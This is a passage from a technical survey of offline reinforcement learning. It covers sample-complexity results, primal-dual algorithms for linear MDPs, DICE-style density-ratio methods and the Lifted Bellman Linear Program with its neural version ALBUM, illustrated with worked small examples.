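| Ozdaglar and colleagues, flow constraint | $\pi^*$ | $w^*$ realizable, sign functions complete | $n^{-1/2}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$ | yes |
| Ozdaglar and colleagues, action gap | an optimal policy that mixes all the optimal actions in the data | $v^*$ and $w^*$ realizable | $n^{-1/2}/\Delta$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, starting from $\mu$ | yes |
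| Chen and Jiang, known gap | $\pi^*$, which is unique | $Q^*$ and $w^*$ realizable | $n^{-1/2}/\Delta$ | $H^3$ | no |
| Liu and colleagues, unknown gap | $\pi^*$, which is unique | $Q^*$ realizable, and either $w^*$ realizable or completeness | $n^{-1/2}/\Delta^2$ | $H^3$ | no |

If $\mathcal V$ and $\mathcal W$ are convex, as they are when they consist of all combinations of fixed features, the regularised objective is concave in $w$ and linear in $v$, and standard gradient methods find an approximate saddle point in a number of steps inversely proportional to the allowed error. With the flow constraint, the learner solves a single convex program.

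Chen and Jiang's search remains hard even when $\mathcal F$ is convex, because two of its constraints can each exclude the average of two permitted functions. These constraints are the screening for a gap and the upper bound on the average Bellman error, which contains a maximum over actions.

Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because representing the average of two networks' outputs usually requires a larger network. The objective is also not convex in the network's parameters. The statistical guarantees still hold if the network class satisfies the assumptions and the optimization algorithm finds the optimum, but none of these papers proves that gradient descent will find it.

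### What the 2026 results settle

Liu and colleagues ask what the learner should do once the data have narrowed $Q^*$ down to a set of candidates. Suppose two candidates remain for a single decision between $x$ and $y$. Candidate 1 gives them values of 1 and 0, and candidate 2 gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Chen and Jiang's rule selects the candidate with the lowest optimal value, which is candidate 2, and takes $y$. This loses 1 if candidate 1 is correct, whereas taking $x$ loses at most 0.02 whichever candidate is correct.

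Liu and colleagues instead choose a policy, or a random mixture $\rho$ of policies, by solving

$$\min_{\rho}\max_{M}\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}\Big[J_M(\pi_M)-J_M(\pi)-\lambda\max_f D^{\pi_M}(f,M)\Big].$$

Here $M$ ranges over the decision processes whose optimal value function is one of the candidates, $\pi_M$ is the optimal policy of $M$, and $f$ ranges over the candidates. $D^{\pi_M}(f,M)$ is the squared total Bellman error of $f$ along the path of $\pi_M$. The learner minimises the worst loss over these processes, but the loss for $M$ is reduced if the candidates still have Bellman error under $M$ along the path of $\pi_M$. This typically happens where data are scarce. The reduction is almost zero for the true process, because the data cover $\pi^*$.

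Since the true process is one of the possible $M$, the learner's loss is at most the value of this game plus $\lambda\max_f D^{\pi^*}(f,M^*)$, where $M^*$ is the true process. The value of the game measures how hard it is to decide, and the added term measures how well the data determine the value function. With a gap $\Delta$ in $Q^*$, the total is at most

$$\frac{H^2}{2\lambda\Delta^2}+2\lambda\max_f D^{\pi^*}(f,M^*).$$

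The last factor is of order $1/n$ if $w^*$ is realizable or the value class is complete. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt n/H$ then gives the $n^{-1/2}$ rate in the table. The learner no longer has to know the gap or interact with the environment, but the bound depends on $1/\Delta^2$ instead of $1/\Delta$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that solving the game exactly is computationally difficult.

The lower bound from the previous section helps explain why a gap is needed. Confusing two nearly equal actions ordinarily causes little loss, but in that lower bound, choosing the slightly worse first action can cause a loss that does not shrink with $\Delta$. The bound also partly answers another question that Ozdaglar and colleagues left open, about how the required sample size must depend on the gap.

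Continuous actions usually have no gap, so Liu and colleagues instead impose a condition on how quickly the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. For objectives that include a penalty for departing from a reference policy, they prove a loss of order $n^{-1/2}$, where an earlier analysis gave $n^{-1/4}$. They measure this loss on the penalized objective. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight $\alpha$, the constant in their bound grows like $1/\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. Bounding the loss in the original reward would require balancing this growth against a bias proportional to $\alpha$, which weakens the rate to $n^{-1/6}$.

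Two other recent papers weaken the assumptions in narrower settings. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that the data need to cover only one policy in a penalised contextual bandit, whereas earlier analyses required all-policy concentrability. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* shows that whole trajectories, already known to help in finding a good policy, also help in estimating the return of a given policy if the behaviour policy is known.

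None of these results settles whether realizability of $v^*$ and $w^*$, with ordinary single-policy concentrability, is enough for a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, a question Ozdaglar and colleagues raise at the end of their paper. The methods in the table that reach $n^{-1/2}$ all need a completeness-type assumption, an action gap or stronger coverage. Zhan and colleagues assume realizability for the regularised problem, rather than the original one, to get their $n^{-1/6}$ rate.

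The lower bound of Liu and colleagues does not rule out a positive answer, because the learner in their setting has no class of density ratios. As in the construction of Foster and colleagues, a realizable $\mathcal W$ would have to be so large that the number of samples allowed by a guarantee depending on $\ln|\mathcal W|$ would already exceed the lower bound.

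## Linear features and primal-dual gradient methods

The guarantees so far assume that suitable function classes are given. If the decision process is linear in known features, linear functions are automatically suitable, and the saddle-point problem becomes small enough to solve with simple gradient steps. As before, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's loss is its shortfall in reward per step, with a target of $\epsilon$.

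### Linear MDPs

Suppose that each state-action pair has a known vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $k$ features. The process is a linear MDP if there are a vector $\omega$ and a vector $\psi(s')$ for each state such that

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\omega,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s').$$

The learner does not know $\psi$. In the simplest case, the next-state distribution of each state-action pair is a mixture of $k$ fixed distributions, and the pair's features are the mixture weights.

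The two-state example needs only three features for its four state-action pairs. Staying in state 1 and moving out of state 2 both lead to state 1 with no reward, so they can share the vector $(1,0,0)$. Moving out of state 1 has the vector $(0,1,0)$, and staying in state 2 has $(0,0,1)$. Then $\omega=(0,0,1)$, $\psi(1)=(1,0,0)$ and $\psi(2)=(0,1,1)$.

For any function $v$ of the state,

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=\phi(s,a)\cdot\Big(\omega+\gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\,v(s')\Big).$$

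The action values of every policy are therefore linear in the features, and linear functions are Bellman-complete. Linear action values would not be enough without linear transitions. In the first lower-bound construction of Foster and colleagues, the action values are linear in two features, but the transitions are not, because both features have the same values on planted and unplanted states.

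### The dual program in feature space

The feature occupancy of a policy is its average feature vector, $\lambda^\pi=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$. Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, use it to rewrite the dual program as

$$\max_{\lambda,\;d\ge0}\;\omega\cdot\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\,\psi(s)\cdot\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

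The objective now has $k$ variables, but $d$ still has one per pair. To remove it, choose a policy $\pi$ and set

$$d_{\lambda,\pi}(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\big[(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\,\psi(s)\cdot\lambda\big].$$

This satisfies the flow constraint for any $\lambda$, which leaves only the $k$ equations that define $\lambda$. With a vector $\theta$ of $k$ multipliers for them, the saddle-point objective is

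$$f(\lambda,\pi,\theta)=\omega\cdot\lambda+\theta\cdot\Big(\sum_{s,a}d_{\lambda,\pi}(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)-\lambda\Big).$$

The learner maximises over $\lambda$ and $\pi$ and minimises over $\theta$, using $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$ as the estimated action value. The algorithm below only produces policies with $k$ parameters, so the policy does not need one parameter per state-action pair either.

### Gradients from single records

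The gradient of $f$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\omega+\gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')v(s')-\theta$, where $v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$. It contains the unknown $\psi$. Let $\Lambda=\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ be the feature covariance matrix of the data. Multiplying the gradient by $\Lambda$ turns it into a data average:

$$\Lambda\Big(\omega+\gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')v(s')-\theta\Big)=\mathbb E\Big[\phi(s,a)\big(r+\gamma v(s')-\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta\big)\Big].$$

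Gabbianelli and colleagues substitute $\lambda=\Lambda\beta$ and take their steps in $\beta$, because the gradient with respect to $\beta$ is the average on the right side, and one record gives an unbiased estimate of it. Since $\Lambda\beta=\mathbb E_\mu[(\phi\cdot\beta)\,\phi]$, a record's weight is $\phi(s,a)\cdot\beta$. If every state-action pair has its own feature, $\beta$ is the density ratio $w$.

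Each round of the algorithm begins with an inner loop that holds the policy and $\beta$ fixed and takes many gradient steps on $\theta$. Every step uses a new record and a starting state $s_0$, and moves $\theta$ against

$$(1-\gamma)\,\phi_\pi(s_0)+(\phi(s,a)\cdot\beta)\big(\gamma\,\phi_\pi(s')-\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad \phi_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a).$$

On average, this vector equals the violation of the $k$ equations. The algorithm then takes one step on $\beta$, raising the weight of features whose recorded reward plus discounted next value exceeds the current estimate. Finally, it multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\alpha\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size, and normalises. The policy depends only on the running sum of the $\theta$ vectors, so the algorithm never stores a table of probabilities. It outputs the policy from a randomly chosen round.

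The proof relies on two properties of $f$. If $\lambda=\lambda^\pi$, the equations hold and $f$ equals the reward of $\pi$ for every $\theta$. If $\theta$ is the vector $\theta^\pi$ of the policy's true action values, $f$ equals the same reward for every $\lambda$. The loss of the policy $\pi_t$ in round $t$ is therefore

$$f(\lambda^{\pi^*},\pi^*,\theta_t)-f(\lambda_t,\pi_t,\theta^{\pi_t}).$$

This difference splits into three parts, which measure how far $\lambda$, $\pi$ and $\theta$ each fall short of a comparison point. The comparison points for $\lambda$ and $\pi$ are fixed, so a standard analysis of gradient steps applies. The comparison point for $\theta$ changes whenever the policy does, which is why $\theta$ has its own inner loop.

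Gabbianelli and colleagues prove a sample complexity of order $\epsilon^{-4}$, because the algorithm's loop needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds with $\epsilon^{-2}$ new records in each. Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the benchmark rate. The computation grows only linearly with the number of records.

### Feature coverage

The bound also depends on how well the data cover the features of the policy that the learner wants to match. The natural measure is

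$$C_\phi(\pi)=(\lambda^\pi)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\lambda^\pi.$$

This never exceeds the largest density ratio $C_\pi$. For any vector $x$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(x\cdot\lambda^\pi)^2=\big(\mathbb E_\mu[w\,(x\cdot\phi)]\big)^2\le\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]\;x^\top\Lambda x.$$

Setting $x=\Lambda^{-1}\lambda^\pi$ yields $C_\phi(\pi)\le\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]$, which is the average density ratio along the policy's own path and so at most $C_\pi$.

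Feature coverage can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite. Suppose the two-state log contains three of the state-action pairs equally often but never a move out of state 2. The policy that always moves then has an infinite density ratio, but its feature occupancy is $(1/3,2/3,0)$ and $\Lambda$ is one third of the identity matrix, so $C_\phi=5/3$. Coverage is finite because the missing pair has the same features as staying in state 1, which the log contains.

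The measure can also be finite when the data miss some features completely. For example, a problem might have one state and three actions with features $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$, and a log that contains only the third action. That action's reward is the average of the other two, so the log determines the value of choosing between them by a coin toss, but not which is better. The coin-toss policy has a ratio of 1 (with a pseudo-inverse, since $\Lambda$ is singular). The coverage condition that Jin and colleagues use for linear MDPs fails here because it averages $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ over the policy's state-action pairs instead of averaging the features first.

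Gabbianelli and colleagues' bound depends on $C_\phi$ only if the learner knows $\Lambda$. Otherwise $\Lambda^{-2}$ replaces $\Lambda^{-1}$ in the coefficient, which can make it much larger. If every state-action pair has its own feature and the data come from the target policy itself, $C_\phi$ is 1, but the version with $\Lambda^{-2}$ equals the number of pairs the policy visits.

Having few features does not make up for poor coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a linear MDP with five features and a coverage constant of 10,000, where the guarantee is vacuous.

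### Reusing the whole dataset

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, eliminate the inner loop and reach a sample complexity of order $\epsilon^{-2}$. They restrict $\lambda$ to weighted averages of the recorded features,

$$\lambda=\frac1n\sum_i c_i\,\phi(s_i,a_i),\qquad |c_i|\le B.$$

Each recorded next state is an unbiased sample of the state that follows its state-action pair, so the same weights applied to the next states estimate $\psi(s)\cdot\lambda$. The learner can therefore estimate the violation of the $k$ equations from the whole dataset and find the minimising $\theta$ at once. For the step on $\lambda$, it estimates $\sum_{s'}\psi(s')v(s')$ by regressing $v(s')$ on the features.

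Reusing records creates a statistical problem because the choices in later rounds depend on the same data as the estimates. The estimates must be accurate for every $\lambda$ and $\pi$ the algorithm might choose, and with $n$ free coefficients there are too many possibilities for the usual argument. Hong and Tewari solve this with a barycentric spanner, a set of at most $k$ recorded feature vectors whose linear combinations, with coefficients between −2 and 2, give all the others. Every permitted $\lambda$ can then be described equivalently with $k$ coefficients.

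The analysis sets $B$ to a bound on the optimal policy's density ratio, and the user must know this bound. The analysis also works with the $\Lambda^{-2}$ version of feature coverage, but Hong and Tewari leave the weaker $\Lambda^{-1}$ version open.

### Constraints as extra rows

Many applications require keeping a cost below a limit while maximizing reward. The expected cost per step is linear in the occupancy measure, so each limit adds one linear constraint to the dual program. If the cost is $\phi(s,a)\cdot\chi$ for a known vector $\chi$ and the budget is $b$, the constraint is $\chi\cdot\lambda\le b$.

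Suppose that in the two-state example each move out of state 1 has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.4. This adds the row $\lambda_2\le0.4$ to the linear program. Moving once and then staying has a cost of 0.5, which exceeds the budget, and the only deterministic policy within the budget stays in state 1 forever and earns nothing. The linear program's solution is $d=(0.2,0.4,0.4,0)$. The corresponding policy moves out of state 1 with probability 2/3 and earns 0.4.

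The multiplier of the new row is the penalty per unit of cost, here 1. With this penalty, staying in state 1 and moving out of it are equally good, so action values alone cannot determine the probability of 2/3, but the occupancy measure does.

Hong and Tewari add a step that sets the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints. In each round, it assigns the largest allowed multiplier to the most violated constraint, or sets all multipliers to zero if no constraint is violated. To bound the multipliers, they assume Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least $\xi$. The returned policy then has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ and violates each constraint by at most $\epsilon$. The required sample size grows by a factor of $1/\xi^2$, so a margin of 0.1 multiplies it by 100. Tightening the constraints slightly in advance makes the policy satisfy the original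 constraints without any violation, but the data must then cover two policies.

### Gradient ascent on feature occupancies

Neu and Okolo (2024), in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent*, remove the need to know a coverage bound. They estimate $\psi$ by regularised regression, minimise the estimated objective over $\theta$ exactly, and treat the result as a function of $\lambda$ and $\pi$ to climb. The update is

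$$\lambda_{t+1}=\frac{\lambda_t+\eta\,\Lambda_n\,g_t}{1+\eta\varrho},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, $\Lambda_n$ is the slightly regularised covariance matrix of the recorded features, and $\eta$ and $\varrho$ are constants that do not depend on coverage. Dividing by $1+\eta\varrho$ pulls $\lambda$ towards zero in every round, so the algorithm needs no explicit limit on its size.

The table compares the results, with $C$ for the coverage measure in each row. It omits logarithms and constants.

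| Method | Coverage measure | User must know | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbianelli and colleagues, $\Lambda$ known | $\lambda^\top\Lambda^{-1}\lambda$ | $\Lambda$ and a bound on $C$ | $C^2k^3/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^4)$ |
| Gabbianelli and colleagues, $\Lambda$ unknown | $\lambda^\top\Lambda^{-2}\lambda$ | a bound on $C$ | $C^2k^2/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^4)$ |
| Hong and Tewari | largest density ratio | a bound on $C$ | $C^2k^3/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ |
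| Neu and Okolo | $\lambda^\top\Lambda_n^{-1}\lambda$ | nothing about $C$ | $C^2k^2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ |

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the better exponents on $1-\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ alone reduce the bound by a factor of a million. Neu and Okolo's guarantee also holds for every comparison policy at once and does not require the recorded pairs to be independent draws. If the user knows a tight bound on $C$, using it to tune the algorithm replaces $C^2$ with $C$.

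The improved algorithm needs less data but not necessarily less computation. The running time of Neu and Okolo's algorithm grows as $n^2$, because the number of rounds is proportional to $n$ and each round passes through all $n$ records. With $n$ of order $\epsilon^{-2}$, the running time is of order $\epsilon^{-4}$, the same as for Gabbianelli and colleagues' algorithm.

### Average reward

Gabbianelli and colleagues also prove an $\epsilon^{-4}$ bound for the undiscounted long-run average reward, the first such bound for offline learning. The program gains one variable, the average reward itself. They assume that each policy's average reward does not depend on the starting state. This assumption fails even in the two-state example, where the policy that always stays earns an average reward of 0 from state 1 and 1 from state 2.

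*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) drops this assumption for problems small enough to tabulate. It shows that data matching the optimal policy's long-run frequencies are not enough. In the two-state example, the optimal policy ends up in state 2 for good, so such data contain no information about how to leave state 1. The data must also include records from these temporary states, but a limited number is enough for any desired accuracy. For large problems with features, *Offline Actor-Critic for Average Reward MDPs* (Powell and colleagues, 2025) reaches $\epsilon^{-2}$ under the weak form of feature coverage.

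### What linearity excludes, and the experiments

The order $\epsilon^{-2}$ is the best possible, so later work has mostly tried to weaken the linear assumption. This assumption is restrictive because with $k$ features the transition matrix has rank at most $k$. In a deterministic process, each row of this matrix has a single 1, in the column of the next state, so rows with different next states are linearly independent. A maze with 10,000 reachable cells therefore needs at least 10,000 features, and the bounds grow with the square or cube of the number of features. The features must also be known in advance.

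Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the Bellman operator maps linear action values to linear ones, and give an efficient algorithm under single-policy coverage. If this assumption holds only approximately, the loss grows with the square root of the error, so an error of 0.01 can cause a loss on the order of 0.1. Their lower bound rules out the linear dependence common in other settings. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, need only linear action values to imitate an expert with $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples.

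*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) extends the constrained algorithm to general function classes and keeps the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate. To rule out suboptimal saddle points, it requires the value class to contain the action values of every policy the learner might consider. This condition holds automatically in a linear MDP.

None of the three main papers on linear MDPs reports an experiment in its main text. Ko and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their algorithm on eight simulated robot-control tasks with cost limits. Of the eight methods they compared, only theirs stayed within the limit on every task. Its average cost was 0.30 times the limit, but its average normalised reward was also only 0.30. Imitating the safe trajectories in the data gave an average reward of 0.52 and an average cost of 0.82 times the limit.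 On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, the new algorithm's reward and cost were both close to zero, so it may have met the limit there by doing very little.

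## Versions for neural networks

The algorithms for linear MDPs need features chosen in advance. A neural network learns its own features, but the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, needs a single loss that it can lower on small random batches of records. A linear program instead has hard constraints, and its saddle-point form requires minimising over one network while maximising over another. The two ways to get a single loss are to change the dual program so that the density ratio has a formula and to replace the primal program's constraints with penalties.

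### A divergence in the dual program

The first route subtracts a divergence, which measures how far $d$ is from the data distribution $\mu$:

$$\max_{d\ge0}\;r^\top d-\alpha\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Md=(1-\gamma)\mu_0,$$

where $f$ is strictly convex. Zhan and colleagues regularise the program in the same way but search for the density ratio in a function class. Here we can eliminate the ratio altogether. With $w=d/\mu$, the saddle-point objective becomes

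$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[v(s)]+\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,e_v(s,a)-\alpha f(w(s,a))\big],\qquad e_v(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')-v(s).$$

For a fixed $v$, each $w(s,a)$ appears in only one term, so we can maximise over it separately. The maximum is a Fenchel conjugate, $f_*(y)=\max_{x\ge0}\{xy-f(x)\}$, and the problem becomes an unconstrained minimisation over $v$:

$$\min_v\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[v(s)]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f_*\big(e_v(s,a)/\alpha\big)\big].$$

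*Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (Nachum and Dai, 2020) derives losses of this kind from a general theorem that converts a convex objective with linear constraints into its dual. The paper handles the condition $d\ge0$ with an extra nonnegative function of the state and action. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) instead builds the condition into the maximisation over $w$, as above.

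Take $f(x)=x^2/2$. The expression $xy-x^2/2$ is largest at $x=y$ if $y$ is positive and at $x=0$ otherwise. Writing $[y]_+$ for the larger of $y$ and 0, the density ratio is $w=[e_v]_+/\alpha$ and the loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[v(s)]+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[[e_v(s,a)]_+^2\big].$$

Since $e_v$ is positive exactly where $v$ violates a Bellman inequality, this is the objective of the primal program plus a squared penalty for violations.

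In the two-state example with uniform data and $\alpha=0.1$, the minimum is at $v=(0.6,1.6)$. Then $e_v$ is 0.2 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2, and negative for the other two pairs. Dividing the positive values by $\alpha$ and setting the negative ones to zero gives $w=(0,2,2,0)$, the optimal density ratio. However, the values in $v$ are too low, since $v^*=(1,2)$. This is because the constraints for the optimal policy's actions must be violated for their weights to be nonzero. If $\alpha$ is above 0.25, the policy changes too. At $\alpha=0.5$, it moves out of state 1 with probability only $5/7$.

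Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with $f(x)=x\log x$. If $d$ ranges over probability distributions, the second term of the loss becomes $\alpha\log\mathbb E_\mu[e^{e_v/\alpha}]$, and $w$ is proportional to $e^{e_v/\alpha}$. Nachum and Dai point out that the resulting loss is the objective of relative entropy policy search (2010). With zero rewards, only the divergence remains, and minimising it imitates the behaviour policy.

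### From a density ratio to a policy

These methods are part of the DICE (distribution correction estimation) family. Early DICE methods estimated the return of a given policy. When the policy is fixed, the flow constraints determine $d$ completely, so replacing the objective doesn't change the solution. But when the learner chooses the policy, the divergence does change the solution, as the last example showed.

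OptiDICE was appealing for its stability, because it uses the formula for $w$ to remove the inner problem and so avoids maximising over one network while minimising over another, which often converges poorly. The resulting loss is convex in $v$, although not in the parameters of a network that represents $v$. Computing the loss never requires the value of an action missing from the data.

The learner still needs a policy, which in a small problem it can get by normalising $w\mu$, as before. With continuous actions it has to fit a policy network. The simplest way is weighted cloning, which maximises the average of $w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the data. Lee, Jeon and colleagues found that this works badly when the optimal policy differs a lot from the behaviour policy, because few records then have a positive weight.

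They instead train a second network to predict $e_v$ for any action, and fit the policy on all recorded states with a penalty for departing from a cloned behaviour policy. This step evaluates the second network at actions the new policy proposes, some of which may be absent from the data. It therefore reintroduces, in a milder form, the extrapolation problem that the loss for $v$ avoids.

Later papers differ on this remedy. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses weighted cloning for continuous actions. *AlberDICE* (2023) warns that cloning can produce an arbitrarily bad policy when several agents act together. For example, suppose two robots pass each other safely if both keep left or both keep right, and the weights favour both arrangements equally. If each robot's policy is cloned separately, each picks a side at random and they collide half the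 time.

On D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, Lee, Jeon and colleagues reported scores competitive with the best methods of 2021. It is hard to say how the approach compares now, because none of the ten established methods in the 2026 benchmark comparison below learns a density ratio.

### A log barrier for the primal program

The second route works with values directly. One option is a log barrier, a standard device in optimisation that adds a cost which goes to infinity as a constraint's slack goes to zero. Lee, Yang and Park (2025), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, apply it to a version of the primal program whose variables are action values:

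$$\min_Q\;\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)Q(s,a)-\eta\sum_{s,a,a'}b(s,a,a')\log\Big(Q(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)Q(s',a')\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ and $b$ are positive weights, and the expression in the logarithm is the slack of a Bellman inequality. At the minimum, dividing each $\eta b$ by its slack gives numbers that satisfy the flow constraints of the dual program. Each number times its slack is $\eta b$, so the duality gap is $\eta\sum b$. Normalising these numbers gives a policy whose loss is at most this gap. Lee, Yang and Park also prove that the largest error in $Q$ lies between $\eta\min b$ and $\eta\sum b/\min\rho$, which are both proportional to $\eta$.

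They then used the barrier to train networks on simulated control tasks where the learner could act. When it replaced the usual loss in deep Q-learning (DQN), the learner did about as well on most of five tasks and clearly better at balancing a pole. In DDPG, a method for continuous actions, the barrier improved results on four of five simulated robots. They caution that the method needs careful tuning. The logarithm is also undefined when a constraint is violated, and a network can easily violate one during training.

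The program has another drawback for offline use. Its constraints contain $Q(s',a')$ for every possible next action $a'$, including actions that the data lack.

### The Lifted Bellman Linear Program

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues solved this problem by using action values and state values together. The core of their Lifted Bellman Linear Program is

$$\min_{Q,v}\;\sum_{s,a}c_Q(s,a)Q(s,a)+\sum_s c_V(s)v(s)$$

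$$\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,a)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\quad\text{and}\quad v(s)\ge Q(s,a),$$

with strictly positive weights $c_Q$ and $c_V$. "Lifted" refers to the larger set of variables. The next state enters only through $v(s')$, so no constraint mentions a next action.

For offline data, Yang and colleagues apply the program to an empirical decision process, which contains only the recorded state-action pairs. The process uses their observed average rewards and transition frequencies, and assigns a value of zero to any state where the data end. Because the program has constraints only for recorded pairs, its solution is the highest value a policy can achieve in this process using recorded actions. They call this value the in-sample optimum.

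The program's only solution is the pair of optimal value functions $(Q^*,v^*)$. Combining the two constraints gives $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$, so $v$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman inequalities and is at least $v^*$ in every state. The first constraint then implies that $Q\ge Q^*$. The pair $(Q^*,v^*)$ is feasible, and because all the weights are positive, any other feasible pair has a higher objective value.

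The weight $c_Q$ on $Q$ keeps the program from overestimating action values. In the two-state example, staying in state 1 has an action value of 0.5 and moving has a value of 1. If $c_Q$ were zero, the program could assign staying any value from 0.5 to 1, and at 1 the two actions would look equally good.

### Constraints over several steps

Suppose transitions are deterministic and the data contain the segment $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_K$. Applying the two constraints in turn gives

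$$Q(s_0,a_0)\ge r_0+\gamma v(s_1)\ge r_0+\gamma Q(s_1,a_1)\ge\cdots\ge\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^tr_t+\gamma^Kv(s_K).$$

The same bound holds for $v(s_0)$ because $v(s_0) \geq Q(s_0,a_0)$. Adding these $K$-step constraints to the program therefore changes neither the feasible set nor the solution. This is still true with random transitions if the constraints use expected values over the behaviour policy's actions and the next states.

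Bad recorded actions produce a low bound, which is weak but still correct. A regression instead fits $Q$ to the $K$-step sum, so bad actions later in the segment pull down the estimate for a good first action.

Continuing the chain to the end of a trajectory gives a bound on the solution itself. Let $G(s,a)$ be the highest return that follows the pair $(s,a)$ on any one recorded trajectory, and let $Q_{\mathcal D}$ be the program's solution. If transitions are deterministic and every trajectory ends in a terminal state, then

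$$G(s,a)\le Q_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\le Q^*(s,a).$$

The upper bound holds because the empirical process offers a subset of the real actions.

For example, let $\gamma=0.5$ and suppose two recorded trajectories pass through state M. The first moves from state X to M with no reward, turns left and ends with a reward of 0. The second reaches M from another state, turns right and ends with a reward of 1. A third, untried action at M would give a reward of 2. For moving from X to M, the best recorded return is 0, the program's value is 0.5 and the true optimal value is 1. The program can combine the start of one trajectory with the end of another, but it does not account for the untried action.

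Yang and colleagues solved the exact program on a 100-by-100 grid that penalizes entering some cells, using data that contain only moves down and to the right. On eight random layouts, the solution was between the two bounds at every recorded pair.

The bounds are much less informative when states are continuous. A recorded state then almost never occurs twice, so no trajectories meet and each state has only one recorded action. The program's solution is just the return of the recorded trajectory. Trajectories can be combined only through the network's tendency to assign similar values to similar states, which the theorem does not cover.

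### Exact penalties

A hinge penalty replaces a constraint $g\le0$ with a term $\lambda[g]_+$, which is proportional to the violation. Yang and colleagues prove that minimising the objective plus these penalties recovers the program's solution exactly if the coefficient $\lambda$ for each one-step constraint exceeds that constraint's optimal dual variable. The dual variable measures how much the objective improves per unit of violation, so with a larger coefficient, any violation increases the penalty by more than it improves the objective.

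In the primal program of the two-state example, the largest optimal dual variable is 0.5, so the penalised problem returns $v=(1,2)$ with any coefficient above 0.5 on all four constraints. With a coefficient of 0.4, the penalty is too small to prevent violations, and $v(1)$ falls to 0. The squared penalty in the dual route, however, leaves some violation at every positive $\alpha$ because it is negligible for small violations.

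### ALBUM

The neural version is called Approximate Lifted Bellman Unconstrained Minimization, or ALBUM. It has one network for $Q$ and one for $v$. For a recorded segment, let $y_k=\sum_{t<k}\gamma^tr_t+\gamma^kv(s_k)$. The loss is the data average of

$$\omega_QQ+\omega_Vv+\lambda_B[y_1-Q]_++\lambda_E[Q-v]_++\lambda_K\big([\bar y_K-Q]_++[\bar y_K-v]_+\big),$$

with $Q$ and $v$ evaluated at the start of the segment. The bar means that the gradient step treats $y_K$ as a constant.

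Treating it as a constant turns out to be essential. Suppose that we lower every value by $c$. The first two terms fall by $(\omega_Q+\omega_V)c$. The target $y_1$ falls by only $\gamma c$, so each one-step violation eventually grows by $(1-\gamma)c$, which is very little when $\gamma$ is near 1. The constant target $\bar y_K$ pushes back at full strength. Yang and colleagues show that the values can drift down without limit unless

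$$\lambda_B(1-\gamma)+2\lambda_K\ge\omega_Q+\omega_V.$$

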